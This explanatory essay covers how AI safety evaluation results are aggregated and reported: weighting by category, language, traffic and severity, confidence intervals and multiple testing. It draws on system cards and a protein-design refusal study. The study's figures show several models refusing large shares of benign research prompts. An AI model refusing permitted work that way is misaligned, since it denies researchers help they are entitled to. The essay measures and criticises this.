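A developer that has measured failure rates by category still has to decide how many of them to publish. The overall rate can be misleading by itself, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic released this model only to selected partners for cyberdefence. The model gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful requests (±0.12 points), compared with 99.27% (±0.07) for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rates are therefore 2.16% and 0.73%, which makes the newer model look about three times as likely to help with something harmful.

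Almost the whole gap came from conversations about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately in more than 25% of them, and Opus 4.6 in less than 5%. If that category supplied 7% of the test prompts, a 20-point gap there would lower the overall rate by 1.4 points, about the whole difference. On a harder set of prompts without the drugs category, the models scored 99.14% and 99.19%, a difference well within the margins of error. The overall figure of "three times as likely" therefore understates the gap for drugs and overstates it for most other subjects.

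The overall rate also depends on how languages are weighted. Anthropic tested seven languages, and a plain average of their rates reproduces both models' overall figures, so each counts for one seventh. The gap between the models was 0.73 points in English and 1.81 in Arabic. For an operator with 80% of its harmful requests in English and the rest spread evenly over the other six languages, the overall gap would be 0.89 points instead of 1.43.

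Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on other measures. It refused 0.06% of benign requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card, it responded appropriately 94% of the time in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. Someone building a mental health service and someone running a forum about drugs could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the card.

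### When the refusal rate misranks models

Weidener and colleagues found a worse problem with single refusal rates. They ran 141 benign, borderline and dual-use protein-design prompts five times each on 19 models. Every model got the same short, neutral system prompt, and a panel of AI judges labelled the replies. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models. The last column is *Youden's J*, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0.

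| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |

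Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, but it refused nearly everything. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh on that measure but had the highest J of the 19 models.

The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7. This doesn't show greater caution about dangerous proteins, because both versions refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. The published 95% interval for Opus 4.7's benign refusal rate, 70.8% to 81.6%, is calculated as if the five replies to each prompt were independent. The increase is real even so, because counting each prompt only once would give an interval of about 63% to 86%, compared with 22% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

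The overall rate weights the three kinds of prompt equally. If a laboratory's requests were 90% benign, 8% borderline and 2% dual-use, Claude Opus 4.6 would refuse 39% of them and GPT-5.5 would refuse 58%, which reverses their order in the table.

J is a better summary than the refusal rate, but it is still a single weighted figure. It ignores the borderline prompts and treats refusing a benign request and fulfilling a dual-use one as equally bad. It also depends heavily on which prompts represent dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues keep a live leaderboard that computes J from a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts instead of the dual-use ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 under that definition, and GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06.

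The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, so a scientist could argue that Gemini was right to answer most of them. With three separate rates, that scientist and a biosecurity officer can each draw their own conclusion. The rates count only refusals, though, so they miss the hedged, partial answers that half of the 18 frontier models often gave to dual-use prompts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

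The table compares Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview with two OpenAI cards from 2026, for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. (Both companies have released newer models since, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17.)

| | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | One overall rate for harmful requests; separate results for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating | A score for each policy area |
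| Over-refusal | A rate for all benign requests and for each language | A chart against safety on harmful requests (Astra) |
| Prompts | 1,000 per category in the harder set | No count beside the scores |
| Margins of error | On overall rates, but not by language | On fixed jailbreak tests (Astra) |
| Languages | Seven, each with its own rate | Several, pooled |
| Traffic weights | None | None for test scores; the GPT-5.6 forecasts come from sampled traffic |

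Readers can use Anthropic's card to recalculate the overall rate for their own mix of languages, but not for their own mix of subjects, because the card gives the drugs result only as "more than 25%". OpenAI gives a score for each subject but pools the languages in its test set, which it says has been multilingual from the start.

OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about what its scores don't measure. It warns that error rates on challenging prompts don't represent average traffic, and that its tests for users under 18 don't estimate how often failures occur in typical use. Anthropic's section on harmful requests has no such warning, although it refers readers to an earlier card for details of the method.

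Changing the categories can also make scores hard to compare across models. The GPT-5.6 card merged hate and harassment into one test, because the two had overlapped, and renamed violence "gore". OpenAI explains both changes, but a reader tracking the hate score across models can't continue with the merged score. A developer can avoid this by reporting one model under both the old and new categories in the release that makes the change. When Anthropic added its drugs category, it also ran the older models on the new set, so the comparison with Opus 4.6 is fair.

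The cards also need to state which system the developer tested. In its tests on challenging prompts, OpenAI runs the model without the finished product's filters. Weidener and colleagues reached Claude through Anthropic's public interface, and all of its refusals on the 15 openly harmful prompts came from a content filter. Rates for the model alone and for the model behind a filter belong in separate rows.

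### A provider's own mix or a common one

Suppose two providers publish over-refusal rates weighted by their own traffic. Model X refuses 0.4% of ordinary requests and 7% of sensitive ones, and model Y refuses 0.6% and 9%. Model X serves many health workers, so 10% of its benign requests are sensitive, compared with 1% of model Y's.

| Mix of ordinary and sensitive requests | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
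| Each provider's own (X 90/10, Y 99/1) | 1.06% | 0.68% |
| A common 95/5 | 0.73% | 1.02% |

The first row gives the share of benign requests that each provider's current users will see refused, which a support team needs to plan for complaints. A hospital choosing between the models would send the same requests to whichever one it bought, so it needs the second row or, better, a row computed with its own mix of requests.

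The gap of 0.38 points between the published rates divides exactly into a part due to the models and a part due to their users:

difference = Σ (average share) × (difference in rates) + Σ (difference in shares) × (average rate)

The first sum is 0.945 × (−0.2) + 0.055 × (−2), or −0.30 points, which is the effect of model X's better behaviour on its rate relative to Y's. The second is −0.09 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 8, or +0.68 points, because sensitive questions make up a larger share of what X's users ask.

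A provider's own mix can also change because of the model's failures. Suppose 3% of model Y's benign requests were sensitive at first, but people who got refusals went elsewhere until the share fell to 1%. The published over-refusal rate would drop from 0.85% to 0.68% because those people had left, even though the model still refused benign requests in each category as often as before. A rate weighted by a fixed standard mix would not change.

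Someone has to choose the standard mix, though, and the choice can change which model ranks higher when neither is better in every category. A model Z that refuses 0.2% of ordinary requests and 15% of sensitive ones has a lower weighted refusal rate than X only if sensitive requests make up less than about 2.4% of the mix. Providers would also have to use the same category definitions, prompts and graders, which they currently don't. It seems sensible for each provider to publish its category rates along with both weighted figures, so that nobody has to accept a standard mix they think is wrong.

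### Weighting by severity

Traffic weights count how often something happens, and the operator can check them by labelling more requests. Severity weights express how bad it is when it does happen, which is a judgement. Writing sₖ for the severity of a failure in category k, the combined figure is

severity-weighted rate = Σ Wₖ × rₖ × sₖ

Adding up failures without weighting them by severity sets every sₖ to 1. The invented assistant's 685 wrongful refusals and 23.5 harmful replies then total 708.5 failures per 100,000 requests. An assistant that fulfilled every request, including all 500 harmful ones, would total 500 and look safer. To avoid that result, a harmful reply has to count for at least 1.44 wrongful refusals. Most people would surely choose a much higher weight, but they would disagree about how much higher.

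Few published tests provide a basis for choosing severity weights. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by prior research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues recommend explaining whether the steps on a scale are equal, grow by multiples or mark a threshold for catastrophe. They point to the scales that security engineers use for software flaws and doctors use for injuries. Without such an explanation, readers can use a scale from 1 to 5 to rank failures, but they can't tell whether five failures at level 1 are as bad as one at level 5.

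A rare and very grave category is the hardest case for a single weighted figure. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with a chemical weapon, and the assistant fulfils a fifth of them. This adds 0.2 to the 23.5 harmful replies per 100,000 requests. If the next version fulfilled all of them, the total would rise by 0.8, far less than its standard error, so nobody reading the total would notice. But an operator with ten million requests a day would send 100 such replies daily instead of 20.

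A severity weight of 1,000 would make the change visible, because this category's contribution would rise from 200 to 1,000. But then the figure would hardly reflect the other harmful requests and would depend mostly on a guessed weight. A separate line for the category would be better, with its own minimum number of prompts and a limit on the failure rate that good results elsewhere can't offset. For example, 300 prompts without a failure would support a claim that the rate is below 1%, whatever the category's share of traffic.

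### A table for the invented suite

The invented suite's results fit in four rows. The intervals are Wilson intervals, and the shares come from a random sample of 10,000 requests that the operator labelled in October 2026.

| Category | Failures | Rate | 95% interval | Share of traffic | Source of share | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 of 200 refused | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 97% | 9,700 labelled, Oct 2026 | 485 |
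| Sensitive but benign | 24 of 300 refused | 8.0% | 5.4% to 11.6% | 2.5% | 250 labelled, Oct 2026 | 200 |
| Plainly harmful | 12 of 400 fulfilled | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 0.45% | 45 labelled, Oct 2026 | 13.5 |
| Harmful and disguised | 20 of 100 fulfilled | 20.0% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 0.05% | 5 labelled, Oct 2026 | 10 |

The two weighted totals go above it:

| Total | Per 100,000 requests | 95% interval | As a rate |
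|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 685 | 250 to 2,450 | 0.69% of benign requests |
| Harmful replies | 23.5 | 14 to 41 | 4.7% of harmful requests |

Readers can see from the counts how little data lies behind the largest contribution and the smallest share. The date matters because a share from October may be wrong by the following summer. If later sources differ by row, for example because the operator deliberately oversamples harmful requests next time, the column can record that too.

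A note under the table should list the model version, the system prompt, whether filters were running, the languages, who wrote the prompts, and who or what graded the replies. It should also record whether the test's builders picked prompts because an earlier model had failed on them, since the intervals don't account for that selection.

### One headline figure or many rows

The best argument for one figure is that operators need it to make decisions. The operator with enough reviewers for 40 harmful replies per 100,000 requests has to compare that limit with a total, because it can't tell from four separate failure rates whether it has enough staff. But a figure constrains the developer only if the limit was public beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticizes Anthropic's biology tests on this point, asking what kind of higher result would have triggered the company's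 next risk threshold.

One figure with weights fixed in advance also stops a developer from reporting only the favourable categories. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one in each of 16 policy areas. Chance alone would make about half of them look safer, and a press release could mention only those. The weighted figure over all 16 would show no clear change.

The same noise produces false alarms. If a developer tests each of the 16 rows for a change at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. Splitting every row into seven languages gives 112 tests and between five and six false alarms on average. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 16 rows a change would be flagged only if its p-value were below about 0.3%.

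This correction also hides real problems. If the assistant's failures on the 400 plainly harmful prompts rose from 12 to 24, the p-value would be about 4%, and after correction this doubling of the failure rate would no longer count as significant. For a safety test, it is better to treat a result that is significant before correction as a reason to retest the flagged rows with new prompts. If 16 categories were unchanged, an average of 0.8 would be falsely flagged in the first test and only 0.04 in both. A developer can also name the few rows it cares about most before running the test, much as Weidener and colleagues registered their analyses in advance.

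Traffic shares may be commercially sensitive. Competitors could learn from them what a company's customers use the product for, and a newspaper could turn a 0.5% share of harmful requests into an alarming headline. An operator that wants to keep its shares private can't publish both a category's failure rate and its contribution to the weighted figure, because dividing the contribution by the rate gives the share. For example, a contribution of 13.5 failures per 100,000 and a failure rate of 3% give a share of 0.45%.

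The operator could publish the category rates and a total weighted by a common standard mix, neither of which reveals anything about its own traffic. It could also publish a rounded total weighted by its own mix and let an outside auditor check the shares behind it. If there are only two categories, such as ordinary and sensitive requests, readers could still work out the mix from the total and the two rates, so the rounding would have to be fairly coarse. A single total reveals much less about the mix when there are many categories.
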